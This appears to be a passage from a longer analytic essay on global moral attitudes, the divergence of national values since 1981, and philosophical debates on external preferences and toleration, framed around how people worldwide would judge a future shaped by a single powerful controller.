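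Adamczyk's earlier work on homosexuality gives wealth a larger role. *Cross-National Public Opinion about Homosexuality* (2017) uses surveys from almost 90 societies and explains the differences in attitudes by economic development, the strength of democratic institutions and the religious context. She was surprised by how many people disapproved of homosexuality in some prosperous East Asian countries. HuffPost reported that her interviews there pointed to obedience, ties to ancestors and the wish to continue the family line as reasons.

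### Since 2013, and between men and women

Between 2013 and 2019, acceptance of homosexuality rose by 22 percentage points in both India and South Africa, by 16 in Turkey and by 14 in Japan. In Nigeria it rose from 1% to 7%. It fell by about five points in Greece and Lebanon.

Moral judgments have not always changed along with acceptance. They did in South Africa, where the share who called homosexuality immoral fell from 62% in 2013 to 49% in 2025, according to MambaOnline's *Almost Half of South Africans Believe Homosexuality Is Morally Wrong* (2026). In the United States, the share went from 37% to 39% over the same period, according to The Advocate's *About four in ten Americans still view homosexuality as immoral, survey finds*, even though acceptance by society rose by 12 points between 2013 and 2019. Perhaps more Americans now tolerate something they still think is wrong. But Pew also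 moved its American survey from the telephone to the internet, where people may admit disapproval more readily, so the switch could be hiding a real decline.

Moral judgments of abortion have changed little since 2013 in several Western countries. Disapproval fell from 25% to 20% in the United Kingdom, from 14% to 11% in France and from 49% to 47% in the United States.

Support for gay rights has recently weakened in some places, which shows that its growth can reverse even if a tipping point sped it up. Across 23 countries, Ipsos found that support for laws against anti-LGBT discrimination fell from 57% in 2021 to 51% in 2025 and was 52% in 2026. In Canada, it fell from 63% to 51% between 2021 and 2026.

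Younger people were more accepting of homosexuality in 22 of the 34 countries in the 2019 survey. Evans and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025 but did not list abortion among the behaviours that divide young and old. Opinion may therefore change more on homosexuality than on abortion as younger generations replace older ones.

In many countries, men are more likely than women to object to homosexuality. In Greece, 40% of men and 20% of women call it immoral. Differences between men and women over abortion are smaller and less consistent. Men object slightly more in seven countries, but women do in Indonesia and Kenya. Women in some countries might therefore not welcome a controller that made abortion legal.

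Politics can divide people far more than age or sex. Pew Research Center's *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (2026) found that 59% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats call homosexuality wrong, and that Republicans are three times as likely as Democrats to call abortion wrong. Knowing an American controller's party would therefore make the controller's views much easier to predict.

### Whether people answer honestly

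People may hide unpopular opinions, and how much they hide can depend on how they are surveyed. When Pew switched from telephone to face-to-face interviews in the Czech Republic, the share who thought society should accept homosexuality fell from 80% in 2013 to 59% in 2019. In Slovakia, where Pew made the same switch, it fell from 66% in 2007 to 44%. Some of the decline may be real, but neighbouring Poland, where interviews stayed face to face, became slightly more accepting.

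A *list experiment* lets people admit a view without stating it. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. They show one group a list of, say, four harmless statements and ask each person only how many they agree with. The other group gets the same list plus a sensitive statement. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 30% of people must agree with the sensitive one, though nobody can tell which people.

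In *The Size of the LGBT Population and the Magnitude of Antigay Sentiment Are Substantially Underestimated* (2017), the economists Katherine Coffman, Lucas Coffman and Keith Ericson compared this method with direct questions that were already private and anonymous, in an online study of more than 2,500 Americans. With the list, people were 67% more likely to disapprove of an openly gay manager and 71% more likely to say that employers should be legally free to discriminate against gay applicants. The participants were not a representative sample. The political scientists Jeffrey Lax, Justin Phillips and Alissa Stollwerk (2016) ran a list experiment on a national sample and found no sign that Americans overall were exaggerating their support for same-sex marriage.

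Both experiments took place in a fairly tolerant country. People who accept homosexuality have more reason to keep quiet where most others condemn it, and Adamczyk notes that people in religious societies may hold back their dissent. Surveys could therefore understate disapproval in Sweden and overstate it in Nigeria, making the gap between them look wider than it is. But if Swedes hid their disapproval as much as Americans hid theirs about gay managers, the true Swedish figure would be about 8% instead of 5%. Most of the remaining gap with Nigeria's 96% would close only if most Nigerians hid their views.

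## Whether societies have moved apart since 1981

Jackson and Medvedev (2024) found in *Worldwide divergence of values* that countries have moved apart, most of all on sex, divorce, obedience and the ending of life. For example, countries differ much more on homosexuality now than they did in the early 1980s, and the gap between Sweden and Nigeria is very wide. Many social scientists had expected trade, mass media and rising incomes to make values more alike.

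### Forty questions and two measures

Jackson and Medvedev, of the University of Chicago's business school, used World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries. Each country had taken part in at least two waves between 1981 and 2022. The survey's combined file contains 1,011 questions, but most appeared in only a few waves. The researchers chose 40 that every wave had included and that concerned values in a broad sense. They then worked through the following steps:

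1. Convert every answer to a scale from 0 to 1. On the ten-point scale for homosexuality, an answer of 4 becomes (4 − 1) ÷ 9, or 0.33.
2. Average the answers to each question in each country and wave.
3. For each question, calculate the spread between countries, which they call *value variation*.
4. For each country, calculate how far it lies from the middle country on each question, then average those distances. They call this *value distinctiveness*:

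distinctiveness = average over all questions of |country's average − median country's average|

In the third wave, for example, Albania scored 0.57 on whether children should learn hard work, and the median was 0.55. That question therefore added 0.02 to Albania's total distance.

Both measures rose over time. Variation increased on 27 of the 40 questions. Across all 40, it rose by an average of 0.004 per wave, or only two or three points out of 100 between the first wave and the seventh (author's calculation). A few questions changed far more, with variation rising by 141% for homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for children's obedience.

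Those percentages compare the first wave with the last, and the set of countries changed greatly between them. One of the paper's analyses includes 11 countries from the first wave and 52 from the seventh. Adding more varied countries to a survey increases the variation in its results even if nobody changes their mind. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the analysis on countries that had taken part in at least three, four or five waves, and on a fixed set of 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Countries had diverged in every version, so the finding that they diverged is more secure than the exact percentages.

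### How a gap can grow

Jackson and Medvedev illustrate the change with two pairs of countries. The table shows the first and last surveys for Australia and Pakistan, and roughly 2000 to 2020 for Canada and Hong Kong.

| Question | Earlier | Later | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality is justifiable (0 to 1) | Canada 0.49, Hong Kong 0.29 | Canada 0.74, Hong Kong 0.44 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
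| Divorce is justifiable (0 to 1) | Australia 0.45, Pakistan 0.10 | Australia 0.74, Pakistan 0.15 | 0.35 to 0.59 |
| Obedience is especially important for children | Australia 39%, Pakistan 32% | Australia 18%, Pakistan 49% | 7 points to 31 points, in the opposite direction |

Australians and Pakistanis moved in opposite directions on obedience in children. At first, Australians were more likely to want obedient children. Both became more accepting of divorce, though Pakistanis only slightly. The paper describes the two countries' early answers as fairly similar, which is true of obedience but not of divorce, where the gap was already large.

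Canada and Hong Kong had almost the same income per person in 2000, about $25,000, and both roughly doubled it by 2020. Acceptance of homosexuality also rose by about half in both places. Because Canada started higher, the same proportional increase widened the gap by half. The two therefore moved apart if you compare the difference between their scores, as Jackson and Medvedev's measures do, but not if you compare the ratio.

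### Which values diverged, when, and who moved

Countries diverged most on homosexuality, euthanasia, children's obedience, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion. All seven questions are closely related to Welzel's emancipative values. Across the 40 questions, countries tended to diverge more on those more strongly related to these values, with a correlation of 0.54. For Welzel's secular values, the correlation was only 0.19, which could easily be chance with so few questions.

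The study therefore doesn't show that countries have moved apart over religion itself. It can't rule that out either, because tolerance of tax cheating was as strongly related to the secular index as confidence in churches was.

Countries with similar proportions of Christians, Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists tended to have similar values, even after allowing for wealth and location.

Much of the divergence also dates from before the 2010s. On the seven questions, variation rose most clearly up to the fifth wave (2005 to 2009) and then levelled off. In the fixed set of 33 countries, distinctiveness was higher in the 2000s than in the 1990s but did not rise further in the 2010s. In the researchers' models, the divergence appears to have slowed gradually rather than stopped suddenly. The evidence that countries grew apart between the 1980s and the 2000s is stronger than the evidence that they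 are still doing so.

Average answers to the seven questions became steadily more emancipative in Europe, Oceania and the Americas, but hardly changed in Asia and Africa. Within Europe, richer countries had more distinctive values, but wealth made no clear difference within Asia or Africa. The divergence came mostly from rich Western countries moving away from the rest of the world, so the views of a typical Western controller on sex and family would probably seem stranger to most of humanity now than in 1981.

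Neighbouring countries seem to have become more alike. The link between geographical closeness and similar values grew from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the seventh, on a standardised scale. Jackson and Medvedev take this as a sign of convergence within regions, but the link would also strengthen if neighbours stayed as different as before while distant countries moved apart.

### Moving the same way at different speeds

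Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, found that moral views are changing in a common direction. They studied 33 moral issues in 94 societies, using the World Values Survey, its European partner and a third international survey. They split the societies into two random halves 300 times and compared how opinion had changed in each half. The correlation between the halves ranged from 0.57 to 0.95.

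On average, people became more accepting of homosexuality, divorce and abortion, but less accepting of adultery. Attitudes to homosexuality changed fastest. The odds that a person considered it justifiable (the share who did divided by the share who did not) rose by a factor of about 1.9 per decade.

This is compatible with growing differences between countries. Suppose that 5% of people in one country and 20% in another accept homosexuality, and that the odds rise 1.9 times per decade in both:

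| Time | Country A | Country B | Gap (points) | Between-country share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 20% | 15 | 5% |
| After 20 years | 16% | 47% | 31 | 11% |
| After 40 years | 41% | 77% | 36 | 13% |
| After 60 years | 71% | 92% | 21 | 7% |

*Invented countries; author's calculations.*

The gap more than doubles in the first 40 years, although both countries are changing in the same way. It narrows later only because Country B has fewer people left who might change their minds. The example shows that a growing gap is weak evidence that two societies will end up with different values. It doesn't show that actual gaps will close, because real countries may not keep changing at a constant rate, or at all.

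Strimling and colleagues also offer a possible explanation for why speeds differ. In their theory, arguments about harm, fairness and liberty appeal to nearly everyone, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity appeal only to some people. Opinions favored by the first type of argument should gradually gain support everywhere, and fastest where many people respond only to that type. To test this, the researchers asked 965 people in Greece and the United States which arguments could support each position. Opinions that the first type of argument favored more strongly had gained more support around the world (a correlation of 0.63). Change was also faster in societies that rely more on such arguments, though the evidence is weaker and covers only 48 societies.

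The theory clearly fails for equal rights for immigrants, which lost support even though fairness arguments favor them. The correlation also can't show that arguments caused the changes, because wealth or education might have made people more receptive to both the arguments and the conclusions.

### Convergence on children but not on sex

Kaasa and Minkov (2020), in *Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?*, reached a mixed answer. They compared 18 countries, chosen to represent the world's cultural variety, in 1995–1998 and again in 2010–2014, with about 30,000 respondents each time. Overall, the countries shifted towards the values typical of rich Western societies, but the distances between them changed differently from topic to topic:

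| Topic | Overall direction | Distance between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Qualities wanted in children | Away from religion and obedience, towards independence and responsibility | Shrank |
| Homosexuality, abortion, divorce and suicide | More acceptance | Grew |
| Importance of religion, work, family, friends and leisure | Religion and work down, the others up | Stayed about the same |

Both studies found divergence on sex, divorce and abortion, which makes that result more convincing, although both used World Values Survey data. Their results on obedience differ. Jackson and Medvedev used data from many more countries, starting in 1981, so the difference could come from a few of the additional countries, such as Pakistan, or from changes before 1995.

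Kaasa and Minkov also provide the more direct evidence on religion. If religion's average importance fell while the distance between countries on it stayed the same, societies still disagree about religion roughly as much as they did in the 1990s. They have moved apart over rules that many religions teach, but not clearly over how much religion matters.

### Whether countries outside the West are changing at all

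Welzel argues in *Why the Future Is Democratic* (2021) that emancipative values are rising in every region, though at different rates, as younger generations replace older ones. The political scientists Roberto Foa, Yascha Mounk and Andrew Klassen disputed this in *Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted* (2022). The dispute was mainly about democracy, but it also bears on whether the gap in values between countries is growing because some are changing slowly or because they are not changing at all.

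The critics' *Online Appendix* (2022) follows 29 countries that the American organisation Freedom House did not rate as free in 1995. Their average emancipative score rose only from 0.35 to 0.36 between each country's first survey since 1990 and its latest. Scores increased in 19 countries, with the largest rises in Colombia (0.14) and Brazil (0.09), and fell in eight, including Bangladesh, Egypt and Nigeria. The average also rose among countries that were already free in 1995.

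Foa and his colleagues trace the disagreement to how Welzel filled in missing years. By their account, he treated every difference between today's young and old as a lasting difference between generations, then added an automatic increase for each passing year. If so, the method would produce a rising trend whatever people told interviewers. It turned several recorded declines, such as those in Pakistan and Turkey, into increases. In *Why the Future Is (Still) Democratic*, Welzel maintained that a global shift between generations is under way.

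The critics' figures come directly from surveys, so they are better evidence of what has happened since 1990. They also fit Jackson and Medvedev's finding that averages in Asia and Africa hardly changed. But an index can stay flat because changes cancel out, such as greater acceptance of homosexuality and a stronger preference for obedient children. So Strimling and colleagues' results for single issues can be right even if the index has barely changed in many places. Either way, free countries moved further than the others, and the gap between them grew.

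### Europe's new dividing line

Welzel's own research on Europe found that some countries became less emancipative. *Clashing Values* (Akaliyski and Welzel, 2020) followed 46 European and former Soviet countries from around 1990 to 2014. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average emancipative score rose from 42.7 to 48.1, while the spread between countries grew from 8.8 to 10.5.

The old division between communist and capitalist Europe had largely disappeared. Former communist countries that joined the European Union moved towards western Europe, which is more direct evidence of convergence within a region than Jackson and Medvedev provide. A new gap opened further east, where scores fell in all five members of the Eurasian Economic Union, a bloc led by Russia. The gap between them and countries oriented towards the EU grew by about 13 points over 20 years. At the end of the Cold War, Belarusians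 had been more liberal than the French or Italians.

The decline in the east is less certain than the widening gap. Akaliyski and Welzel had to measure two of the index's four parts with one question each instead of three. The critics' *Online Appendix*, which uses some later surveys, shows a large fall only in Kyrgyzstan. It shows a small fall in Armenia, no change in Belarus and a slight rise in Russia.

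Akaliyski and Welzel think identity drove the split. Once people came to see sexual freedom and gender equality as Western, leaders who opposed the West could gain support by rejecting them. Allowing for economic and social development reduced the difference between the two blocs but did not remove it. However, the researchers had no direct measure of identity for all the countries. If they are right, a controller who promoted these values as a Western achievement could harden opposition to them. Albania's score rose considerably while it sought EU membership, so a Muslim-majority country can also move toward these values.

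### Does modernization widen differences?

No independent team appears to have published a full reanalysis of Jackson and Medvedev's results. *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (2026) builds on them. Thomas Talhelm, who wrote it and works at the same business school, suggests that modernization can act like water on a seed, because wealth gives people the means to act on values they already hold. Inglehart, by contrast, expected societies to move in the same direction on parallel paths, so their differences would persist but not grow.

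Talhelm adds evidence from China, where rice farming historically required more cooperation than wheat farming. Between 1982 and 2020, the correlation between a province's history of rice farming and signs of collectivism, such as three generations sharing a home, rose from 0.18 to 0.38. The economies of rice provinces also grew slightly faster, so these provinces should have become more individualistic if wealth alone determined individualism. But a correlation can rise without the differences between provinces getting larger, and this evidence concerns household arrangements rather than moral opinions.

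Talhelm suspects that modernization makes behaviour that depends on money more alike, while attitudes diverge. As most countries develop, birth rates fall and divorce becomes more common, whatever people think of divorce. This would explain how family life could converge while disagreement about its rules grew. But the Chinese evidence does not fit this idea well, because its measure of collectivism includes divorce and living alone, which Talhelm expects to converge.

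Elites may be an exception to the divergence. In *World Value Drift*, a blog post about Jackson and Medvedev's results, the economist Robin Hanson guesses that elites around the world are closer to the rich Western trend than other people. Hanson gives no survey evidence, but Jackson and Medvedev cite research that found that better-educated people in many countries are culturally closer to Americans. A controller from a conservative country could therefore be much more liberal than most people there.

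## Living by a norm and wanting others to live by it

Two countries can have very different values without causing a problem for either. If Pakistanis only wanted to avoid divorce themselves, and Australians only wanted to be free to divorce, a single controller could satisfy both by letting people decide for themselves. But many people also care how others live, so how bad someone would find the future a controller creates depends on how much their values concern everyone's lives rather than just their own.

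### Personal and external preferences

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal from external preferences in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). A personal preference is about what I do or get, while an external preference is about what other people do or get, according to BLTC Research's *Preference*. A woman's wish to marry another woman is personal. Her neighbour's wish to stop her and her brother's wish that she be free to do it are both external. Some wishes are a mixture. A mother who wants her children to grow up on a street where everyone keeps the Sabbath wants something for her own family, but she can have it only if the neighbours keep the Sabbath too.

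Dworkin argued that when governments add up what people want, they should not count external preferences, which are preferences about what other people get. Suppose a town can build either a swimming pool or a theatre. Forty people would use the pool and 50 would use the theatre. Another 20 would use neither but support the pool because they admire athletes, so the pool wins by 60 to 50. Dworkin called this double counting, because other people's approval gives the swimmers' wishes extra weight. If a majority instead thinks gay men deserve less, counting that opinion gives gay men's own wishes less weight, and the government no longer treats them as equals.

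The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that nobody counts twice in such a case. The 20 admirers have one vote each, like everyone else, and ignoring those votes means not counting the admirers at all.

The economist John Harsanyi wanted to exclude fewer preferences. In an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), he argued that utilitarians should ignore preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He reasoned that utilitarians care about other people's wishes out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person does not oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. He conceded that philosophers still lacked a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate.

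The two rules treat many religious people differently. A Christian who wants strangers to give up a sin because she fears for their souls is acting from goodwill, so Harsanyi's reason for excluding some wishes doesn't apply to hers, but Dworkin's does. Harsanyi also wanted to replace people's actual preferences with their "true" ones, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. Her wish might fail that test if there is no God, as many atheists' wishes might if there is one.

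Both philosophers were trying to avoid results that almost everyone finds repugnant. Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that the mere presence of a small minority distresses them. If every preference counts, expelling the minority could be the best policy. The philosopher R. M. Hare replied that no real hatred is intense enough to justify this. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, pointed out that the hatred needn't be extreme if the majority is large enough. Even if expulsion harmed each victim 1,000 times as much as it benefited each member of the majority, the total benefit would exceed the total harm once the majority outnumbered the victims by more than 1,000 to one. A controller who added up the wishes of eight billion people would often encounter such ratios.

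However, excluding external preferences already favors the liberal side. A devout person may care more about whether humanity obeys God than about anything in their own life, and Dworkin's rule doesn't count that wish. Sen and Williams note that anyone who gives personal preferences more weight has rejected *welfarism*, the view that only people's welfare or satisfied preferences make an outcome good. Some other value, such as a right to run one's own life, must justify the extra weight. Chang accepts this and presents the exclusion as part of a liberal theory.

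Abortion shows how hard it is to apply the rule neutrally. Whether an opponent of abortion is defending a victim or interfering in a stranger's private decision depends on whether a fetus is a person, and the two sides disagree about that.

Any prediction of how people would judge a controller's future has to include their external preferences, because people will judge it by everything they care about. Whether a controller *ought* to give those preferences any weight is a separate moral question.

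### Devlin and Hart on enforcing a shared morality

Some people think a society may enforce its norms even where nobody in particular is harmed. The best-known modern defence of this view came from Patrick Devlin, an English judge. In 1957 a government committee under John Wolfenden recommended that Britain stop punishing men for private, consensual sex with other men, arguing that some private immorality is not the law's business. Devlin attacked that argument in a 1959 lecture, *The Enforcement of Morals*.

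Devlin argued that people need shared ideas about right and wrong, as well as shared institutions, to form a society. If people stop sharing those ideas, the society can fall apart. He concluded that a society may protect its morality by law, as it protects its government by punishing treason, and that no area of private life is off limits in principle. His example was monogamy, which England adopted because it was Christian. He thought that by his time it had become so much a part of English life that removing it would damage the whole society, whatever people believed about God.

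Devlin did propose limits on enforcing morality by law. He thought lawmakers should tolerate as much freedom as the society can survive, respect privacy where possible and be slow to change the law, because moral opinion shifts. He would judge what the society could not tolerate by asking what an ordinary jury would condemn after discussing it. He took real disgust, but not mere dislike, as a sign that a practice had reached the limit of tolerance.

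Hart answered in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963). He agreed that every society needs some shared rules, such as those against violence and dishonesty, but saw no evidence that private sexual behaviour threatens a society's survival. He also thought Devlin had confused the claim that a society needs some common morality with the claim that it consists of the particular morality it has now, which implausibly implies that any change in moral opinion would destroy it. Finally, Hart argued that if the law protected people from the distress of knowing about private behaviour they think wrong, everyone would be free to do only what nobody seriously minded.

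Parliament legalised private sex between men in England and Wales in 1967, and the country did not disintegrate. A defender of Devlin could reply that the country's common sexual morality weakened afterwards. The two sides disagree about whether that was a loss.

Devlin's argument supports whatever morality a society already shares. It would favour laws against homosexuality in Nigeria, and it could favour making a conservative religious minority in Sweden accept equality between men and women. It gives little support to a controller who imposes one sexual code on the whole world, because humanity has no common morality on these questions and the controller would be overriding the shared morality of many societies.

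### Sen's liberal paradox

External preferences also cause trouble for a controller who wants to be liberal. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) showed that respecting private choices can conflict with respecting what everybody wants.

Two people, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it or nobody does. Their rankings, from best to worst, are:

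- **Prude:** nobody reads it, Prude reads it, Lewd reads it. (Prude would rather suffer through the book than let it corrupt Lewd.)
- **Lewd:** Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, nobody reads it. (Lewd would enjoy the book, but would enjoy Prude's discomfort even more.)

A liberal says that people should decide for themselves what they read. The *Pareto principle* says that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, it is better. Together, they give three results:

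| Comparison | Who settles it | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads or Prude reads | Prude, because only Prude's reading is at stake | Nobody reads |
| Nobody reads or Lewd reads | Lewd, because only Lewd's reading is at stake | Lewd reads |
| Prude reads or Lewd reads | Both, because they agree | Prude reads |

Prude reading is better than Lewd reading, which is better than nobody reading, which is better than Prude reading. The ranking is circular, so whichever outcome a government picks, another is better by the same principles. Sen proved that no method of ranking outcomes can work for every possible set of preferences, follow unanimous preferences and give at least two people the final say over even one private matter each.

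The circle depends on external preferences. If Lewd cared more about reading the book than about Prude's discomfort, the two would no longer agree on the third comparison, and the best outcome would be for Lewd to read it. The exact pattern may be rare in religious life, since few devout people would commit a sin to stop a stranger from committing it. Still, a controller cannot promise both to leave private life to individuals and never to choose an outcome that everyone likes less than another.

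One proposed solution is to let people give up their rights. Karni, in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, describes a version by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Prude has a right not to read the book. But if Prude uses that right, Lewd will read the book, the outcome Prude likes least. Prude therefore does better to waive the right and read it, on condition that Lewd doesn't. Both prefer this to Lewd reading it, and nobody has forced either of them. Chang also favours rights that people can give up, and argues that they follow naturally from liberal principles.

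But such a deal needs enforcement, because Lewd will be tempted to pick up the book a week later. The Crooked Timber blog post *Lewd and Prude* (2009) points out that the state would then have to fine Lewd, and imprison Lewd for refusing to pay. A government that punishes people for reading a novel is hardly liberal, even if they once agreed not to read it. Someone would also have to check that Prude was really reading the book and not just pretending. A controller with advanced AI could probably watch everyone closely enough to enforce millions of such deals, but many liberals would find that surveillance worse than the original problem.

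Sen preferred to give up the Pareto principle as a universal rule. If rights matter in themselves, a government may ignore both people's preference that Prude read the book, because that preference rests on what each wants the other to do. Lewd then reads it and Prude doesn't. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, whose argument Chang discusses, see this as a serious problem, because anyone who puts fairness or rights above the Pareto principle must sometimes choose a rule that makes everyone worse off.

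The economist James Mirrlees thought that governments could ignore some distress over what other people read if those who felt it "could just decide not to be unhappy". That may be reasonable when the distress is about a novel, but a believer who thinks that millions of people are heading for damnation can't simply decide not to mind.

According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that the conflict can arise even when a theory allows for people seeing the same act differently, as when Prude sees corruption and Lewd sees entertainment. Allowing for such differences had been another hoped-for way to remove the conflict.

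### A simple model of toleration and enforcement

How strong must external preferences be for enforcing a norm to satisfy people better than tolerating other ways of life? Suppose a share *s* of people hold a traditional norm. Each of them gets a value of 1 only if everyone complies with it. Under toleration, they get a value *a*, between 0 and 1, from living by it themselves. Everyone else is permissive and wants only to live as they choose.

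| Group | Share of people | Value under toleration | Value under enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | s | a | 1 |
| Permissive | 1 − s | 1 | 0 |

The average value is sa + (1 − s) under toleration and s under enforcement. Toleration therefore has the higher average when:

sa + (1 − s) > s, or a > 2 − 1/s

If fewer than half of people hold the norm, toleration has the higher average whatever *a* is. If 60% hold it, toleration has the higher average as long as its holders get more than a third of the full value from living by the norm themselves. If 90% hold it, that share must be more than 89%. As with Williams's prejudiced majority, enforcement can therefore have the higher average when the majority is very large, even if its members care only a little about how others live.

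Dworkin's rule of ignoring external preferences amounts to setting *a* at 1 for everyone. That alone guarantees that toleration does better, however many people hold the norm.

The model also assumes that permissive people have no external preferences, which is unrealistic. Many would be unhappy about women in traditional communities who cannot leave a marriage or go to university. Suppose this reduces a permissive person's value under toleration from 1 to 0.7:

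| Share holding the traditional norm | Lowest *a* at which toleration matches enforcement | The same if permissive people get 0.7 under toleration |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 75% | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.89 | 0.92 |

*Author's calculations.*

A permissive majority could also want to enforce its own norm. If enforcement gave permissive people 1 and traditional people 0, and 10% of people were traditional, the average would be 0.9 under enforcement and at most 0.73 under toleration. A secular majority could then close down strict religious communities by the same arithmetic that lets a devout majority ban same-sex marriage.

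The model also treats one person's loss of full value as equal to another's. Harsanyi thought such comparisons reasonable because people are broadly alike, but many economists and philosophers reject them. Averaging also ignores fairness. Enforcement leaves every permissive person with nothing, and some people would refuse to impose that on a minority regardless of the average. If permissive people kept half their value under enforcement, the threshold at 60% would double from 0.33 to 0.67.

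Traditional people may also value enforcement less than they do in the model. A believer who wants others to worship sincerely gains little if they worship out of fear. The model also holds everyone's values fixed, although a controller who enforced a norm for generations would probably change how many people believed in it.

### How many people want religion in the law

No international survey measures *a*, but some come fairly close to asking whether people want their norms to bind others. *Comparing Levels of Religious Nationalism Around the World* (Silver, Evans and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew survey of nearly 55,000 people in 36 countries in early 2024. In 35 of the countries, interviewers asked how much influence the country's main religious text should have on its laws. People who answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount" (or, in the United States, "some") then said which should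 count for more if the text and the will of the people conflicted.

| Country and text | Text should influence the laws | Text should override the people | Text should have influence, but the people should override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh (Quran) | 95% | 77% | 15% |
| Indonesia (Quran) | 87% | 66% | 21% |
| Kenya (Bible) | 86% | 63% | 23% |
| India (Hindu teachings) | 81% | 37% | 41% |
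| Thailand (Buddhist dharma) | 72% | 15% | 56% |
| Brazil (Bible) | 66% | 53% | 10% |
| United States (Bible) | 49% | 28% | 19% |
| Turkey (Quran) | 41% | 17% | 23% |
| Sweden (Bible) | 10% | 3% | 6% |

The second question, whether a religious text should prevail over the will of the people, is a better measure of support for enforcing religious norms. Thais are slightly more likely than Brazilians to want religion to influence the law, but most Thais would let the public overrule it, while most Brazilians would not. More than half of all adults would put the religious text first only in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Ghana and Brazil.

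Countries differ about as much over religious influence on the law as they do over abortion. The spread is 25 percentage points and the between-country share of variance is 25%. For putting the text above the people, the figures are 20 points and 21%. (These are the author's calculations, with the Bible as Nigeria's text.)

As with abortion, people seem to absorb much of their view on whether the Bible should influence the law from the country around them, and having a religion matters less than one might expect. In Colombia, 41% of people with no religion think the Bible should have a great deal of influence on the law, compared with 16% of Christians in Spain. Americans who pray daily are far more likely to think so than other Americans (40% against 9%), but in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria daily prayer makes no difference.

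Support for a religious text's influence often falls when the text belongs to another religion. Silver and colleagues found that 68% of Nigerian Muslims would let the Quran override the will of the people, but only 14% of Nigerian Christians would. In India, 63% of Muslims accept some influence for Hindu teachings, but only 10% would let them override the will of the people. Nigerian Muslims are an exception, since 43% would let the Bible do so, close to the 49% of Nigerian Christians who would.

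Pew also asked Muslims in six countries whether sharia, or Islamic law, should be the official law *for Muslims*. The share in favour was 93% in Malaysia, 90% in Bangladesh, 88% in Indonesia, 76% in Nigeria, 46% in Israel and 32% in Turkey. Among Israeli Jews, 34% wanted halakha, or Jewish law, to be the state law for Jews. About nine in ten ultra-Orthodox and religious Jews wanted this, compared with 4% of secular Jews.

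Many of these answers are external preferences, because a law based on sharia or halakha would bind members of the religion who would rather not follow it. Seven in ten secular Israeli Jews strongly oppose such a law, which would apply to them too. The answers don't show that people want to impose religious law on outsiders. A controller who let each religion govern its own members would satisfy many supporters of religious law, but dissenters inside each group would have to live under it.

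Fewer people take a strongly religious position on every question. Pew classed people as *religious nationalists* if they belonged to the country's main religion, thought belonging to it was very important to being truly part of the nation, thought it very important that the national leader share their beliefs, and wanted the religion's sacred text to influence the law and take priority over the will of the people. They made up 46% of adults in Indonesia, 45% in Bangladesh, 32% in Kenya, 6% in the United States and under 1% in Germany and Sweden. UNDP's gender index counted anyone who gave a single biased answer, whereas Pew's measure required people to meet every criterion, so it can miss people who want some religious enforcement. For example, 13% of Americans want the federal government to declare Christianity the official religion, about twice the share whom Pew counted as religious nationalists.

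A tolerant controller can meet other religious demands more easily. In Nigeria, 72% of Christians and 82% of Muslims said it was important to have a president who stands up for people with their religious beliefs. One leader could defend both groups' freedom to worship, but could not let both groups' scriptures override the law.

All these questions concern the respondent's own country. A Kenyan who wants the Bible to govern Kenya may not care much about the law in Sweden, so the figures could greatly overstate how many people want their religion to govern the world. Some respondents may also have been thinking of laws against theft or corruption rather than rules about marriage and sex.

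Pew's questions on law measured external preferences only on the religious side, but permissive people have them too. Ipsos, for example, found wide support for protecting gay people from discrimination, which is a preference about how employers and landlords act. Most supporters would say they are protecting victims, as many opponents of abortion also say.

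## How a secular controller's future would look to religious people

A tolerant secular controller would close no churches and punish nobody for praying. Many secular people would expect believers to be content with that, for reasons that fit into a short argument:

1. Most of what religious people want is the freedom and means to live by their faith.
2. A tolerant secular controller would give them both.
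3. Whatever they still lacked would matter little to them.
4. So the future would be good by the lights of religious people.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and they clearly are for some believers. A Danish Lutheran who goes to church only at Christmas would probably miss nothing. Some devout people could be better off than they are today. About 1.7 million Muslims made the pilgrimage to Mecca in 2025, and at that rate it would take more than 1,000 years for each of the world's two billion Muslims to go once. A controller with advanced AI could pay everyone's fare and perhaps make room for more pilgrims. The argument is weaker for believers whose faith makes demands on society as well as on themselves.

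### What freedom of worship leaves out

Some religious practices need other people. Orthodox Jews need ten men for certain prayers, and a Sabbath on which the whole town rests is different from a private day off. The philosopher Charles Taylor described a larger loss of this kind in *A Secular Age* (2007). He argued that it was almost impossible not to believe in God in the Europe of 1500, but that belief is now one option among several and often not the easiest. A Christian in a tolerant secular future could say all the prayers of a Christian in 1500 without living in a society that takes God for granted.

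The best secular reply comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that free people who reason carefully will go on disagreeing about religion and the purpose of life. He called this *reasonable pluralism* and thought only oppression could keep a whole society loyal to one view of these questions. If Rawls was right, a tolerant controller doesn't take the shared faith of 1500 away from anyone, because it had already ended once people were free to disagree.

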